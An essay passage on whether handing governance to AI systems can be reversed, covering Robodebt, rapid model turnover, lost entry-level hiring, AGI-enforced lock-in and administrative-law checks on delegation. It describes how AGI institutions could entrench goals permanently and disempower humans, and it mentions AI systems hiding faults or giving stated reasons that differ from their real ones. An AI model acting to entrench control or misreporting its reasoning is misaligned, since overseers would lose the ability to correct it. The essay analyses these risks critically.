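Software also changes quickly. Phasing out leaded gasoline meant waiting for drivers to replace their cars, whereas one update can reach every user of an online service overnight. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo writes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people, so an organisation may be able to remove a bias from an algorithm that it could not remove from a human judge.

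Robodebt weakens this argument. The government switched the scheme off within about two months of the Solicitor-General's advice, so technology caused almost none of the five-year delay. Fast updates help with premise 5 only after the people in charge accept that something is wrong.

AI may also reduce the work needed to go back, as it already has for translating COBOL. It could teach people lost skills, reconstruct undocumented procedures, or run the old and new methods side by side to compare them. This help distinguishes AI from the historical cases, but it is least useful when people have stopped trusting AI. A government that suspects its AI systems of hiding faults can't safely use them to design their replacement. It would need an older or independently built model that it had reason to trust.

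### Reasons AI may be harder to reverse

One reason the historical comparison breaks down is that AI systems are replaced so quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and was replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2 by November 2026. Suppose a hospital needs a year to evaluate a system that its supplier replaces every four months. By the time the results arrive, the supplier will have replaced the system three times and can say that the problems the hospital found are out of date. Other organisations may have redesigned their work around the system in the meantime.

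Frequent replacement also creates more occasions to reconsider a deployment and gives users less time to depend on any one version. This is a good reason to expect that a faulty model can be withdrawn, but a weaker reason to expect that people can reverse the decision to delegate work to AI. A hospital could change its AI supplier every year for a decade without reconsidering whether AI should read its scans.

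Competition is another obstacle, because a company or country that stops alone may lose ground to those that continue. Anthropic gave this reason for changing its policy. But competition also gives customers alternatives, and an affordable substitute was one of the better predictors of reversal in the earlier technology cases. Few companies can build the most advanced models, so an agreement would need fewer participants than the move to IPv6. It could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, but training runs are harder to detect than CFC factories, and CFCs had substitutes.

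A profession can also shrink without the skill loss described in the skill-erosion models, if employers stop hiring beginners. This would make an AI deployment harder to reverse, because a company can ask 45 people it dismissed by mistake to return but can't recall people it never trained. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of this fall.

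Countries have rebuilt lapsed skills before, though slowly. Employers could also pay to train apprentices even while AI does most of the work, but that training may never be needed.

### Institutions that AI enforces

In all the historical cases, people carried out the decisions, and people change their minds, retire, quarrel and die. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove this source of change, so that an institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

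First, the institution stores its goals digitally, including complete AI minds that can judge new situations, and preserves them with error correction and copies in many places. Second, it stops its officials from drifting away from those goals. It can restart an original copy to decide a difficult case, or have many copies vote. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, although voting would not help against a flaw that all the copies shared. Third, the institution prevents outsiders from overthrowing it, which requires military and economic dominance and enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival.

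A company can restore an old model from stored copies, so a government could restore an old AI official the same way. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

MacAskill also thinks rulers could start with much less. If they secured power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each extension has a 90% chance of success, the rulers have only a 59% chance of securing five in a row, and they will almost certainly lose power eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each extension, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

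Past attempts to make rule permanent have always failed, but MacAskill thinks a future one could succeed. He compares history to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable while it spins but still comes to rest. Societies have kept changing because rulers died, new technologies upset their plans, and rivals attacked them. He argues that advanced technology could end all three.

The argument depends on aligning AGI, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if alignment fails, the result may be permanent human disempowerment, not a return to ordinary politics. The paper claims only that permanent institutions enforced by AGI are feasible, not that they are likely, and people might refuse to create an institution they could never change. AGI that can enforce a permanent constitution could enforce an expiry date just as faithfully, which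 would make reversal more dependable than any human promise, but someone would have to build the expiry date in at the start.

History is a poor guide to whether people could reverse a handoff that gave AI systems control of the law. Prohibition was easier to repeal because police took bribes, juries refused to convict, and legislators who had voted for the ban changed sides. Such a handoff could remove all three factors.

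### Borrowing from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo suggests treating AI in a similar way to the agencies that American administrative law governs, so that limits and reviews surround each delegation:

- The people delegating must state a purpose and principles to guide the system, instead of granting it general power.
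- Some decisions, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept or how the military may use autonomous AI, might have to stay with people or require close human direction.
- The system must give its real reasons and consider all the evidence, so that reviewers can check the process even if they can't judge the answer.
- The people affected must have a chance to comment, and the system must respond to them.

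For example, an AI system might research and propose the capability level at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation. An accountable person would then accept or reject the proposal.

This would address several of the failures described so far. A narrow delegation is easier to withdraw than a general one, and a duty to explain decisions makes mistakes easier to notice. But courts can question an agency's officials and require it to produce documents, whereas an AI system's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Caputo hopes tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning will eventually make AI easier to check than an agency. He presents the proposal as preliminary, with no exact rules for when to delegate.

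Robodebt also shows that a well-developed system of administrative law may not be enough protection. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that income averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants never learned of the rulings and the scheme continued. To prevent this with delegated AI decisions, a reviewer would need direct access to the system's records, and a ruling against the system in one case would have to apply to everyone in the same position.
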